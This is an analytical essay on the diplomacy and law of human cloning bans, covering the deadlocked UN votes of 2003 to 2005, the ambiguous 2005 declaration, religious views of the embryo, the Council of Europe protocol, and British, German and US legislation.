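The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. Another 17 states were absent, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. The following counts come from comparing the United Nations record of the vote with the lists of sponsors and the membership of the two blocs at the time. The groups overlap, and the count for the Islamic bloc covers the 56 members that had a vote at the UN.

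| Group | For the delay | Against | Abstained | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors of the Belgian text (14) | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sponsors of the Costa Rican text on 20 October (56) | 0 | 53 | 0 | 3 |
| Organization of the Islamic Conference (56) | 30 | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| European Union (15) | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The Islamic states supplied only 30 of the 80 votes, though they are usually credited with or blamed for the result. The other 50 votes came from countries including every sponsor of the Belgian text, as well as France, Germany, India, Russia, Singapore and South Korea. Most of the countries able to do the research voted to wait, with the United States, Australia and Israel the main exceptions.

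At least three sponsors of the Costa Rican text missed the vote: Benin, Côte d'Ivoire and Turkmenistan. There may have been others, because the list of sponsors grew after 20 October. Any one of them could have defeated the motion by voting against it, because a tied vote counts as a rejection. All three belonged to the Islamic bloc, so voting would have meant breaking with either the bloc or their fellow sponsors. Their delegates may have stayed away on purpose, or they may have been somewhere else that morning.

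The Washington Times (2003) reported that American officials claimed more than 100 countries had committed to supporting their text. James Cunningham, the US deputy ambassador, complained that opponents had used a procedural device to hide a "significant majority" for a total ban. The vote does not show whether such a majority existed, because states did not always vote according to which ban they wanted. Australia preferred the Belgian text but voted against the delay. Austria also voted against the delay, having said it would accept either approach, whichever was quicker. Mexico opposed all human cloning but voted for the delay because it thought a universal treaty needed consensus.

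France and Germany also voted to wait, having made the same choice a year earlier. Christian Much had told the committee on 21 October that "consensus later" was better than "vote now". Nigeria's delegate complained about the repeated delays. The committee had put the question off for one year in 2002 and was now putting it off for two, and the delegate asked whether it would choose four next time.

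The General Assembly then shortened the delay. The committee had only made a recommendation, which the Assembly could ignore. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *UN to revisit cloning in one year*, supporters of a comprehensive ban planned to force a second vote in the Assembly, but delegates reached a compromise on the morning of the session. On 9 December 2003 the Assembly decided, without a vote, to return to the subject in 2004. It took no action on the committee's recommendation or on a new proposal from Costa Rica.

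### Three blocs and three outcomes

A simplified example may help explain why two years of debate produced so little. The numbers are invented and the preferences are reconstructed, as no delegation published a ranking of the outcomes. Suppose there are 100 states and three possible outcomes: a narrow treaty, a comprehensive treaty and no treaty. Forty states want to protect research cloning, 40 want to ban it, and 20 are undecided and would rather wait.

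| Bloc | Votes | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research camp | 40 | Narrow treaty | No treaty | Comprehensive treaty |
| Total-ban camp | 40 | Comprehensive treaty | No treaty | Narrow treaty |
| Undecided states | 20 | No treaty for now | Unsettled | Unsettled |

The important entries are the second choices of the two large camps. The British statements are good evidence of one camp's second choice. In the other camp, an American official said in 2002 that no decision was better than a bad one, and the Holy See (2003) argued that a partial convention might deal with some issues for a while but could create greater problems later.

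With these rankings, neither treaty can win a majority against having no treaty. The total-ban camp and the undecided states reject a narrow treaty by 60 to 40, and the research camp and the undecided states reject a comprehensive treaty by the same margin. This happens even though all 80 states in the two camps would like a treaty of some kind and all 100 may object to cloning babies.

However, this result depends entirely on the 20 undecided states, and the real undecided states did not always want to wait. In 2002 the Islamic bloc asked for talks on reproductive cloning first. If the 20 states in the example rank a narrow treaty first, it beats each alternative by 60 to 40. That fits the slight advantage the narrow ban seems to have had in October 2002. In 2003, Much made a stronger claim, telling the committee that France and Germany had had "a clear majority" the year before.

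The second test is whether the Costa Rican text would have passed in November 2003 if Iran's motion had failed. Arnold Pronto, a lawyer who has written about the talks, thinks it would have, and this seems likely. Committees normally vote on rival proposals in the order they receive them, so the Costa Rican text would probably have come first. Abstentions do not count towards the result, and some governments that were willing to vote for more time would have found it awkward to vote against a ban on human cloning. In the example, the comprehensive treaty needs the vote of only one of the 20 undecided states if the other 19 abstain.

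At least one side could probably have won a vote. There may well have been a majority for a narrow mandate in 2002 and for a comprehensive one in 2003. Each time, the states that might have lost preferred to avoid the vote, and enough others agreed with them.

But a majority vote could produce only a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the treaty would have bound only the states that ratified it. The undecided states matter much less at ratification, because few of them have laboratories that can clone human embryos. The outcome depends on whether the countries with such laboratories join, and in the example neither camp will join the other's treaty.

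The comprehensive treaty would have failed worse than the narrow one. A narrow treaty without the United States would have left out the country where Zavos and the Raelians were based, but it might have bound most of Western Europe, China, Japan and South Korea. A comprehensive treaty would have lost most of those countries and might not have gained the United States. A Western European diplomat predicted that a vote for a comprehensive ban would lead to "a convention ratified by a few states". A Middle Eastern diplomat told the Center for Public Integrity that the Americans would find it difficult to ratify the convention they were promoting. The Senate had not even passed a domestic ban on all cloning.

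A government can stay out of a treaty it dislikes, but the treaty can still affect politics in that country. This gave both camps a reason to fight over a mandate that could not have bound them. Opponents of research cloning expected a narrow treaty to make the research look respectable everywhere, while scientists feared that a comprehensive treaty would do the opposite. Jose Cibelli, who did cloning research at Michigan State University, suggested that the US government might use a UN convention to put pressure on the Senate.

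The example also makes the camps look more rigid than they were. Austria would have accepted either approach. Monaco wanted a total ban but said it would support a text that allowed consensus. France was preparing a law against research cloning and Germany already had one, so both could have accepted a comprehensive treaty domestically. A compromise aimed at governments like these might have won over many of them, but it would still have had to satisfy the United States and the United Kingdom, and neither showed any sign of changing its position.

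The delay hurt the total-ban camp more than the research camp. Without a treaty, research cloning remained legal wherever national law allowed it, which was close to what the research camp wanted. Heinrich Hahn, a Danish diplomat, told the Center for Public Integrity that "Time is on our side", because five more years would bring significant research. The total-ban camp had kept the UN from giving research cloning even implied approval, but it had not stopped any experiments.

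## The 2005 declaration and the argument over human dignity

In October 2004 the Sixth Committee took up cloning for the fourth year in a row, considering two drafts that had barely changed. According to Arsanjani, a lawyer in the UN's Office of Legal Affairs, more than 60 governments sponsored Costa Rica's mandate for a comprehensive ban and more than 20 sponsored Belgium's mandate for a narrow one. By 19 November both camps had stopped pressing for a treaty and agreed to work on a declaration.

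### Why both camps settled for less

Supporters of the comprehensive ban could probably have won a vote. C-Fam's *UN to Reach Final Decision on Human Cloning*, written on the eve of the November decision, said their text was likely to win. C-Fam is a campaign group and had every reason to say so, but the lists of sponsors support its prediction. As in 2003, however, countries with laboratories would stay out of the treaty. According to the United Nations record of the October debate, the British ambassador, Emyr Jones Parry, repeated that his government would neither negotiate nor sign such a convention. Belgium's delegate, Marc Pecsteen, warned against "a symbolic victory lacking any genuine effect".

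The comprehensive ban was also losing some support. Angola, Chile and Malawi withdrew as sponsors. Angola and Malawi belonged to the Southern African Development Community, whose health ministers had met in August and decided to set up an expert committee on research cloning. Botswana, speaking for the community, said its members would refuse to be party to a hasty decision.

The narrow camp had fewer votes and had been relying on delay. According to Arsanjani, a delay would have kept its options open if the American election brought in a new administration, but George W. Bush won a second term on 2 November. China had offered what it called an important concession, agreeing that a treaty against reproductive cloning could also contain rules on research cloning. This did not help much, because the other side wanted to prohibit research cloning and China was offering to regulate it. Turkey,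 speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, again asked both camps not to force a vote.

A declaration gave each camp something. Opponents of research cloning could get a statement from the UN within months instead of waiting years for a convention. The countries with laboratories avoided the risk of a treaty that would stigmatise their research. Some delegations also hoped to write a declaration and then return to a treaty.

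Italy introduced the draft that replaced the two rival mandates. The UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 28th meeting* (2005) includes a later speech in which Costa Rica's ambassador, Bruno Stagno Ugarte, said that Costa Rica and Belgium had negotiated most of the wording and that Italy joined when their talks stalled. Italy then replaced "being" with "life", which Stagno called a "small but clever change". Some supporters of the narrow ban thought Italy had moved too soon, before the two sides had finished agreeing on a text.

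The change of one word mattered a great deal to governments that allowed research cloning. They could promise to prohibit the cloning of human beings, because they did not regard a five-day-old embryo as a human being. Making the same promise about human life would have been much harder, since the embryo is alive and its cells are human.

A working group met for three days in February 2005 to finish the text. Its chairman, Mohamed Bennouna of Morocco, produced a compromise and then withdrew it, and Honduras reintroduced it as its own proposal. The Sixth Committee voted on the Honduran proposal on 18 February.

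### The six paragraphs

The declaration that the UN General Assembly adopted has six operative paragraphs. In (a), the Assembly asks states to protect human life "adequately" when they apply the life sciences. Paragraph (b) deals with cloning, and (c) with genetic engineering techniques that may be contrary to human dignity. In (d), the Assembly asks states to prevent the exploitation of women, in (e) to pass laws "without delay" to carry out the first four paragraphs, and in (f) to consider diseases such as AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria when they fund medical research. Versions of (c), (d) and (f) had appeared in the Costa Rican drafts, so the supporters of a comprehensive ban got more of their programme into the text than the paragraph on cloning.

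Paragraph (b) calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are ...". "Inasmuch as" usually means "because", which would make every form of human cloning incompatible with dignity and the protection of life. But it can also mean "to the extent that", in which case states need only ban the forms that violate dignity or endanger human life. No international body is responsible for deciding which forms those are, so each government would decide for itself.

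The French and Spanish versions, "dans la mesure où" and "en la medida en que", are closer to the second meaning. China's delegate complained that the translators had got the phrase wrong in Chinese.

Delegations that voted for the text disagreed about what they had approved. The American delegate said the committee had called on all states to prohibit every form of human cloning. Russia's delegate hoped that states would ban reproductive cloning but allow research cloning where it did no harm to human dignity. Both statements appear in the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005).

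The British government voted no, although it could have adopted the Russian reading and voted yes. Its delegate said that some states had relied on the ambiguity of "human life", but that the United Kingdom could not do so in good faith because others might interpret the text as a call for a total ban. China and Japan gave similar reasons for voting no. Diplomats often use vague wording to get past a disagreement, but this works only if each side can accept the other's interpretation. Countries that licensed research cloning expected campaigners to quote the American interpretation against their scientists for years.

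### The votes of February and March 2005

Belgium proposed three amendments to the Honduran text. The first would have restored a reference to Article 11 of UNESCO's 1997 declaration that was in Italy's draft but not in the Honduran text. The second would have deleted paragraph (a), which Pecsteen thought raised a much wider and more controversial subject than cloning. Canada's delegate complained that the talks had strayed into reproductive rights, presumably meaning abortion. The third would have removed the words about human life from paragraph (b) and had states prohibit reproductive cloning outright, but other forms of cloning only "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity".

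| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the Honduran text before Italy's draft | 69 | 39 | 39 |
| First amendment: restore the reference to Article 11 | 59 | 47 | 41 |
| Second amendment: delete paragraph (a) | 48 | 57 | 42 |
| Third amendment: rewrite paragraph (b) | 52 | 55 | 42 |
| Declaration in the Sixth Committee, 18 February | 71 | 35 | 43 |
| Declaration in the General Assembly, 8 March | 84 | 34 | 37 |

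The United States, Italy and Costa Rica voted against the first amendment, although it only restated that reproductive cloning violates human dignity. They wanted to protect a text they had negotiated, and they also disliked any wording that separated reproductive cloning from other kinds. The third amendment failed by three votes. Germany, Mexico, Chile and Ecuador, which had all supported the first amendment, abstained. If all four had voted for the third, it would have passed by 56 to 55.

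As a result, after more than three years of talks, the declaration mentions reproductive cloning only in its preamble and not in its operative paragraphs, although it was the one practice that every government condemned. The preamble mentions it because Belgium won one vote out of three.

The 84 votes in favour on 8 March came from 44 per cent of the UN's 191 members. According to the UN record of the talks, seven more delegations said afterwards that they had meant to vote in favour, but their votes would still have left the declaration short of half the membership. Germany's delegate had already pointed out this weakness in February and said that it was not a day to celebrate.

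### Germany in favour, Spain against

Germany had proposed the narrow treaty in 2001, and Spain had written the main case against it in 2002. On 8 March 2005 Germany voted for the declaration and Spain voted against it.

German law already banned all human cloning, so Germany could vote yes under either reading of paragraph (b). Its delegation had also changed its position. Germany did not sponsor the Belgian draft in 2004, which Arsanjani connects with a more conservative approach to stem cell research at home. C-Fam claims some credit for the change, saying it had exposed the gap between German law and German diplomacy. In February 2005 Christian Much argued that the Honduran text should be taken first because it was more likely to win a clear majority. After years of waiting for consensus, he seems to have wanted the talks to end with some result.

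A socialist government took office in Spain in 2004 and slightly relaxed the restrictions on stem cell research. Arsanjani suggests that this is why Spain stopped sponsoring the Costa Rican draft. Spain abstained in the committee in February and voted no in March.

Other countries' votes were also hard to predict from their laws. Canada, Norway and France all prohibited research cloning but voted against the declaration. France's parliament had passed its ban in August 2004, while allowing some research on embryos for five years. France thought a country could forbid research cloning at home without asking everyone else to do the same. Norway saw no merit in a non-binding text that had to go to a vote.

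### The Islamic bloc steps aside

In 2003 the Organization of the Islamic Conference stopped the committee from choosing between the two mandates, by 80 votes to 79, but in 2005 it let the vote go ahead. Turkey, speaking for the bloc, said that a declaration would have value only if every state approved it, and that the bloc reserved the right to abstain.

Many of the bloc's members did not follow its position. A comparison of the roll calls with the bloc's membership shows that 24 members abstained in February, while 17 voted in favour and none voted against. In March, 23 voted for the declaration, 18 abstained, Gabon voted against and 14 did not vote. Of the 30 members that had voted for the delay in 2003, ten now voted in favour, including Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Sudan.

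If all 24 abstainers had voted no in February, the text would still have passed by 71 to 59. Abstaining was also good diplomacy. Arsanjani calls the bloc's insistence on consensus a "safe strategy" because it kept members on good terms with powerful states in both camps. It could also help them in the negotiations on the nuclear terrorism treaty, where they had more at stake.

The Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban* reports that many Islamic states abstained for a more principled reason: they had not agreed whether embryonic stem cell research was a valid medical pursuit or the destruction of human life. Both explanations are probably true, and the second reflects a division among Muslim scholars.

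### Catholic, Islamic and Jewish views of the embryo

The Holy See (2004) made the most complete religious argument in the talks. In a paper dated 27 September, it told the committee that it supported research on adult stem cells and opposed cloning embryos for any purpose.

The paper first denied that there are two kinds of cloning. It argued that because both uses begin with the same process, all cloning is "reproductive" at first and produces a new organism with its own identity. It then defined dignity as an intrinsic worth that all human beings share equally, whatever their physical or intellectual condition. It rejected "attributed dignity", its term for worth measured by ability or by the value others place on a person, because that standard permits discrimination.

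The paper concluded from these premises, as the Vatican's observer had in 2001, that research cloning is worse than reproductive cloning. On this view, a cloned child at least has the chance to be born, but a scientist who clones an embryo for its cells uses a human being as laboratory material. This explains why opponents of research cloning preferred no treaty to a narrow one, which they thought would ban the lesser wrong and leave the greater one legal. C-Fam argued that a narrow treaty would even have required the greater wrong, because a cloned embryo that nobody may implant has to die.

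The argument is consistent, but it depends on the premise that a blastocyst is a human being. That premise does not follow from the definition of dignity, even if all human beings have equal worth. Catholics usually express it by saying that human life begins at conception. A cloned embryo is not conceived in the ordinary sense, since no sperm fertilises the egg, and the Holy See's paper relied instead on the claim that cloning creates a new individual organism. Costa Rica's foreign minister, Roberto Tovar, put the same view more simply, saying there was no essential difference between an embryo, a child and an adult.

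South Korea's delegate, Shin Kak-soo, denied this and said that a blastocyst did not yet represent human life. British law took a position in between by allowing research on embryos up to 14 days old, which makes sense if an embryo deserves more protection as it develops.

The paper also repeated Spain's medical warnings from 2002 and added that embryonic stem cells had not yet produced one unqualified therapeutic success, even in animals. These claims could persuade people who did not share the Vatican's view of the embryo, but the Holy See would have opposed the research even if the treatments had worked.

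Islamic law has no single authority on the question. A well-known hadith, a saying attributed to the Prophet Muhammad, describes the embryo as passing through stages of forty days before an angel breathes the soul into it. Many jurists therefore place ensoulment 120 days after conception, and others place it at about 40 days. Scientists take stem cells from an embryo on the fifth or sixth day, long before either date. But some jurists protect the embryo from the beginning, and a scholar who accepts the later date may still object to creating an embryo in order to destroy it. A Muslim government could find religious support for either side, which helps explain why the bloc asked for more time.

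The Talmud describes the embryo as "mere water" for its first forty days, and many rabbis give an embryo outside the womb even less standing. Jewish law also attaches great weight to healing the sick. Many Jewish religious authorities, including Orthodox ones, have therefore accepted research on very early embryos, though some are uneasy about creating embryos for that purpose. These views do not fully explain why Israel voted with the United States against the delay in 2003 and abstained on the declaration in March 2005.

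### The appeal to respect for differing views

The United Kingdom and Singapore answered the Vatican mostly by arguing about who should decide. Jones Parry said British society had debated embryo research for more than 20 years and over 70 per cent of the public supported research cloning. The United Kingdom respected the cultural, social and religious differences that led other countries to a different conclusion, and "asked for the same respect in return".

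Singapore's ambassador, Vanu Gopala Menon, was blunter. The United Nations' *Some Delegates Favour Convention Imposing Total Ban* (2004) reports him as saying that no one had a monopoly over truth and that it was "the start of evil" to think otherwise. He pointed out that the two drafts were not opposites, because the opposite of the Costa Rican text would have forced every country to permit research cloning. The Holy See had said that honesty required scientists to pursue the uncontroversial research first, and Menon replied that honesty equally required diplomats to ban reproductive cloning first, since everyone agreed on that.

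India also said that every country had the right to choose its technology, and complained that rich countries already restricted the technology developing countries could obtain. Zimbabwe's delegate, Boniface Chidyausiku, called reproductive cloning "ungodly" but compared the fear of research cloning to the alarm over Copernicus and the first heart transplants.

The British appeal to diversity was a good argument to make in a body whose treaties bind only the states that join them. It was weaker as moral reasoning, because it could not persuade anyone who believed that the research killed human beings, and few people think that states should respect one another's differences over murder. The Holy See argued in its paper that the world "cannot take two different roads" on the matter and that humanity needs a common understanding of what a human being is. The British were not relativists, since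 they wanted a worldwide ban on reproductive cloning and would not have accepted cultural differences as an excuse for allowing it. They appealed to diversity only where governments disagreed, as a way to live with the disagreement.

The two sides also disagreed about what they were meant to discuss. Chidyausiku observed that the agenda item was about reproductive cloning and that other delegations had strayed beyond it. In *Intervention by the Holy See at the General Assembly*, Migliore (2004) claimed that the real purpose, "in spite of the agenda item's name", had always been to find a legal framework for work on stem cells.

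### How dignity widened the talks and then stalled them

Any government could argue from human dignity. A country without laboratories or a biotechnology policy could still hold that people should not manufacture other people, and its vote counted as much as China's. This is largely why a proposal about a technique that few countries could perform attracted more than 60 sponsors. A debate about laboratory licences would have interested perhaps 20 governments. For poorer countries, dignity also covered their worry about the trade in human eggs.

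The word "dignity" also made it difficult to bargain. Governments can often compromise on a date, a sum of money or how strictly to license an activity, but they can hardly agree that an embryo has partial human dignity, or has it only in some countries. Tovar told the committee that it had to choose between "utilitarian ethics" and "humanist ethics", and a delegate who sees the choice that way cannot easily propose a compromise.

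Some delegations at the UN suggested a compromise that would let each country define "human being" in its own law, as the Council of Europe's 1998 protocol against cloning does. Arsanjani reports that supporters of a comprehensive ban would not accept it. The compromise failed because it would have kept the language of dignity while letting the United Kingdom and China exclude the embryo.

Yet vague language about dignity had worked before. When governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, Brazil proposed saying that God created human beings in his image. China's delegate objected that his country's traditions differed from those of the Christian West. The negotiators chose secular words that, as Eleanor Roosevelt later recalled, each of them could accept for their own reasons. The declaration passed by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. In 1997, UNESCO's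 member states likewise agreed on Article 11, which used the term "human dignity" without defining it.

In 1948 the delegates disagreed about why human beings have dignity. They could leave that open, because a Christian and a Confucian who gave different reasons would still have protected the same people. The disagreement in 2005 was about which entities have dignity, and a government deciding whether to license a laboratory would have had to face that question however the declaration was worded. UNESCO's 1997 consensus was also easier to reach than it now looks. Scientists first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, so research cloning still had little practical purpose and few governments had reason to defend it.

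### Did the talks fail because they lost their secular tone?

Arsanjani concludes that the talks previewed the impasses that international lawmaking will face "when negotiations lose a secular tone". Much supports this conclusion. The Vatican's premise about the embryo ruled out the one treaty every government could otherwise have joined, and several delegations openly treated the question as one of ultimate belief.

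Countries with similar religious traditions often voted differently, which suggests that religion was not the main cause. Belgium, Brazil, France, Lithuania and Spain have large Catholic traditions and voted against the declaration in March, while Italy, Ireland and the Philippines voted for it. Poland, the home country of Pope John Paul II, voted no in February and yes in March. The Islamic states split three ways.

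Spain is the most useful case because its government changed between 2002 and 2005 while its religious make-up did not. Electoral politics affected the American position too. Support for the comprehensive ban was associated with the Republican party, and Arsanjani notes concerns that stem cells had become an election issue, making it harder for the administration to moderate its position. On the day Bush was re-elected, California voters approved $3 billion for the research his government was campaigning against at the UN.

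Commercial interests also divided states. Arsanjani cites *Financial Times* figures showing that Bayer, Pfizer, Roche and two other drug companies had each filed between 30 and 40 families of stem cell patents since 2000. Of the 14 governments that had sponsored the Belgian text in 2003, 11 voted against the declaration in March 2005, including the United Kingdom, China, Japan and Sweden, which all had scientists who might use the technique. Commercial interest does not explain every vote either. Cambodia, Jamaica and Tonga voted against the declaration despite having almost no industry to protect, and the United States, which had the world's largest, voted for it.

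Not every objection to research cloning was religious. Germany's strict law stems at least as much from the memory of Nazi medicine as from Christian teaching, and people can worry about the sale of eggs without any religious belief. A secular committee would still have had to decide whether scientists may create and destroy human embryos, and secular people disagree about that too. Religion's main effect was to make some governments unwilling to set the question aside. Without the Vatican and its allies, the states would probably have agreed on a narrow treaty in 2002 or 2003 and continued to argue about research cloning afterwards.

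## The cloning bans that did pass: a European protocol and national laws

Europe already had a binding treaty against cloning people when France and Germany raised the subject at the United Nations. The treaty came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that now has 46 members and is separate from the European Union. The Council opened it for signature in Paris on 12 January 1998, less than eleven months after the news about Dolly, and nineteen countries signed that day. Laurance, who covered the signing for *The Independent*, called it the first binding international ban on human cloning.

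The drafters could work quickly because they were adding a protocol to an existing treaty, the Oviedo Convention on biomedicine. The Council of Europe usually puts general principles in a convention and detailed rules in protocols, which governments can then agree on one at a time (Tober 2006, *Towards an International Convention Against Human Reproductive Cloning*).

### A ban that does not define "human being"

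Article 1 of the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) prohibits "any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another human being". The ban covers copies of living and dead people. Article 2 bars governments from making exceptions under a clause in the convention that lets them restrict its rights for reasons such as public safety.

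Minnesota Daily's *European countries sign ban on human cloning* noted that the protocol mentions no sanctions against countries that fail to carry it out. The protocol does extend the convention's other provisions to cloning, including one that requires countries to provide appropriate penalties in their own law. No international body inspects laboratories or prosecutes anyone.

The protocol's drafters left the definition of "human being" to domestic law, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection* (1998). A country that regards a five-day-old embryo as a human being must therefore ban research cloning, while a country that thinks human beings begin later need only prevent the cloning of babies. The Netherlands chose the narrowest definition, declaring on signing that the term covered only people who had been born.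 Even under that definition, the ban would apply before a birth, because Article 1 covers any intervention "seeking" to create a cloned human being, and a doctor who implants a cloned embryo is presumably seeking to create one.

This wording let governments that disagreed about embryos sign the same text. They could leave the term open partly because Article 18 of the convention already prohibited creating human embryos for research, and a country must join the convention to join the protocol. The explanatory report relied on Article 18 as a barrier against misuse, and left the use of embryonic cells in cloning to a future protocol on embryo protection.

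That protocol never came. The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) lists later protocols on transplants, biomedical research and genetic testing, but none on embryos. European governments had banned the cloning of people first and put off the harder question, as France and Germany later proposed to do at the UN. Opponents of research cloning who doubted that a second treaty would follow the first could cite Europe as a good example.

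Article 18 also restricts less than it appears to. Tober concludes that the convention and the protocol together effectively prohibit only reproductive cloning, because each country decides which stages of life it protects. Spain has ratified both, and its 2007 law on biomedical research forbids creating embryos for research but allows scientists to use nuclear transfer to obtain stem cells. The law can do both because it defines an early embryo as developing from a fertilised egg, and nuclear transfer does not involve fertilisation.

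### Twenty-four parties, without France, Germany or Britain

The protocol needed five ratifications to take effect. Slovakia, Slovenia, Greece and Spain were the first four countries to ratify it, Georgia became the fifth in November 2000, and the ban entered into force on 1 March 2001. By 14 November 2025 it had 24 parties, just over half of the Council's members. The most recent, Türkiye, ratified in 2017. Another nine countries had signed without ratifying, including Italy, Sweden and France. Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, the United States and the Holy See could also have joined, but none signed.

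Neither France nor Germany, the two governments that asked for a worldwide treaty, has joined the European protocol. Germany has signed neither the convention nor the protocol. France ratified the convention in 2011 but has still not ratified the protocol. This is surprising, because by 1999 President Chirac was criticising countries that had not signed, on the grounds that they might offer a safe haven to scientists.

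The British government gave a procedural reason for not signing. In a written answer (UK Parliament, 1999), the health minister Baroness Hayman said that the United Kingdom fully supported the protocol's principle but had to sign the convention first. The government was still consulting on parts of the convention that she called "entirely unrelated to cloning". Another parliamentary answer linked the consultation to the law on people who lack the mental capacity to make decisions.

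This may well have been true in 1999, but it hardly explains why the United Kingdom was still outside the convention 26 years later. Article 18 is a more likely obstacle, because British law has allowed scientists to create embryos for research since 1990. The Minnesota Daily reported at the time of the signing that Britain found the protocol too rigid.

The German government, by contrast, said it had no reason to sign because its own law was stricter than the protocol, according to EBSCO's *European Nations Sign a Treaty Opposing Human Cloning*. This argument is weak because the convention expressly allows countries to keep stricter laws. But Germany had already clashed with the United Kingdom over embryo research during the drafting of the convention, and had abstained in the vote on it along with Belgium and Poland. Signing might have looked like approving the weaker standard. Spain made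 much the same objection to Germany's own proposal in 2002.

At the UN, supporters of a comprehensive ban refused to let each country define "human being" for itself, although some of them had accepted this in Europe. Spain and Portugal had ratified the protocol before the talks began, and Italy had signed it. In Europe they already had Article 18, which restricted the creation of embryos, so leaving the term undefined seemed to concede little. No worldwide treaty had such a restriction, so the same wording in a UN convention would have left China, South Korea and the United Kingdom free to clone embryos, which the ban's supporters wanted to prevent.

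### A court case and an emergency Act in Britain

The United Kingdom at first relied on licensing to prevent reproductive cloning. Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, anyone who wants to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body needs a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. The regulator would have refused a licence to clone a baby. In 2001 Parliament added three purposes for which the regulator could license embryo research, including the study of serious disease, which made it possible to license research cloning.

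The ProLife Alliance, which opposed all embryo research and wanted to prohibit human cloning, challenged this in court. The 1990 Act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", and nuclear transfer does not involve fertilisation. On 15 November 2001 the High Court agreed that the Act did not cover cloned embryos. Klotzko explained in *A cloning emergency in Britain* that the ruling removed both the basis for licensing research cloning and the means of stopping reproductive cloning.

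The government introduced a bill on 21 November. The House of Lords completed its remaining stages on 26 November, the House of Commons took all of its stages on 29 November, and the bill became law on 4 December, according to the Department of Health's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001), the official notes to the Act. It became law 19 days after the ruling and eight days before the UN General Assembly set up its committee on cloning.

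The UK Parliament's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* created a single offence, placing in a woman "a human embryo which has been created otherwise than by fertilisation", with a maximum penalty of ten years in prison. Ministers could pass the Act so fast largely because it did not deal with research. They had a large majority in the Commons and did not need the support of those who also wanted to ban research cloning.

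The Court of Appeal overturned the High Court's ruling in January 2002, and the House of Lords, then the highest court, unanimously upheld that decision in 2003. Both courts read the 1990 Act as having always covered cloned embryos, so in their view the gap Parliament had hurried to close had never existed. The new Act was still useful because it made reproductive cloning a crime, rather than something the regulator would refuse to license. The regulator kept its power over research, and in August 2004 it granted a team at Newcastle University the first licence to clone human embryos.

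In 2008 Parliament replaced the Act with a broader rule. The law now describes the embryos that a doctor may implant in a woman and forbids implanting any others. A permitted embryo must come from an egg fertilised by a sperm, and nobody may have altered its DNA or added cells to it. Ministers can make exceptions to prevent serious mitochondrial disease. This approach should cope better with new techniques, because it already forbids implanting embryos made in any other way.

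### Germany's strict law and its gaps

Germany's Embryo Protection Act, also passed in 1990, prohibits both reproductive and research cloning. It sets a prison term of up to five years for anyone who artificially produces an embryo with the same genetic information as another embryo, a fetus or a person, living or dead.

The German Act has much the same flaw as the British one, because lawmakers wrote both before Dolly, with fertilised eggs in mind. Its definition of an embryo begins with a "fertilised human egg cell". The Act also requires "identical" genetic information, but a clone usually differs slightly from its donor because its mitochondria come from the egg. Tober puts the difference at 0.01 to 0.02 per cent.

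Most German legal scholars think the Act covers nuclear transfer anyway, since parliament clearly meant to ban cloning. A minority disagree, pointing out that courts should interpret criminal laws narrowly. A government report in 1998 recommended closing the gap in the definition of an embryo. Germany, which has perhaps the best-known ban on research cloning, therefore relied on a disputed interpretation to enforce it. In Britain, a judge had at first rejected a similar interpretation.

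The Act also makes it a crime to implant a cloned embryo, which leaves the question of what should happen to one that somebody has made illegally. Some German scholars asked whether the Act required doctors to end a pregnancy that had begun with a cloned embryo. Tober argues that it does not, since the law has long punished incest without requiring anyone to abort the child. But Tober accepts that an embryo in a dish cannot survive if nobody may implant it, and that this is hard to reconcile with the right to life in the German constitution. American opponents of narrow bans call them "clone-and-kill" laws, because they allow scientists to create a cloned embryo but never to let it be born. A comprehensive ban like the German one can also lead to an embryo's death, but only after someone has broken the law, whereas under a narrow ban this would happen routinely.

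German politicians disagreed about whether to seek the same rules abroad. In February 2003 the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, voted overwhelmingly to call for a worldwide ban on all human cloning. Stafford reported in *German cloning clash* that the opposition and medical groups accused the Foreign Ministry of ignoring the vote. About 40 countries were supporting a statement for a total ban, but the ministry had not signed it. The ministry still thought only a narrow treaty was possible, so German diplomats were arguing against what their own parliament had asked for.

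### The deadlock in the US Congress

No US federal law makes it a crime to clone a human being. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, part of a report that opposes all human cloning, traces the attempts to pass one. Vernon Ehlers, a Republican congressman, introduced the first bill within days of the news about Dolly, with a civil penalty of up to $5,000. In early 1998 Senator Dianne Feinstein, a Democrat, proposed a fine of $1 million for implanting a cloned embryo. Her bill explicitly protected research cloning, and it would have expired after ten years.

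In later bills, Republicans generally sought to ban all human cloning, while Democrats generally sought to ban only reproductive cloning. Exceptions included Orrin Hatch, a conservative Republican senator who repeatedly introduced bills that would have allowed cloning for research with some restrictions.

On 31 July 2001 the House of Representatives passed a comprehensive ban by 265 votes to 162. Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican, introduced the bill, and 63 Democrats voted for it while 19 Republicans voted against. The bill would have set prison terms of up to ten years and banned the import of cloned embryos and products made from them. The House passed it again on 27 February 2003, by 241 to 155.

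The Senate never voted on its own version, which Sam Brownback of Kansas had drafted. A contested bill there generally needs 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, and neither camp could count on that many. Senators who wanted to protect research cloning preferred no law to Brownback's, and those who regarded the research as killing felt the same about Feinstein's and Hatch's. In 2007 the House voted 213 to 204 against a narrow ban from the Democrat Diana DeGette.

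In 2001 Congressman Brian Kerns of Indiana proposed a compromise that would have made it illegal to clone an embryo with the intention of implanting it. This would have banned reproductive cloning without requiring anyone to destroy an existing embryo. But it answered only part of the objection to a narrow ban, because scientists could still have created embryos for research. Prosecutors would also have had to prove what a scientist intended before the embryo was implanted.

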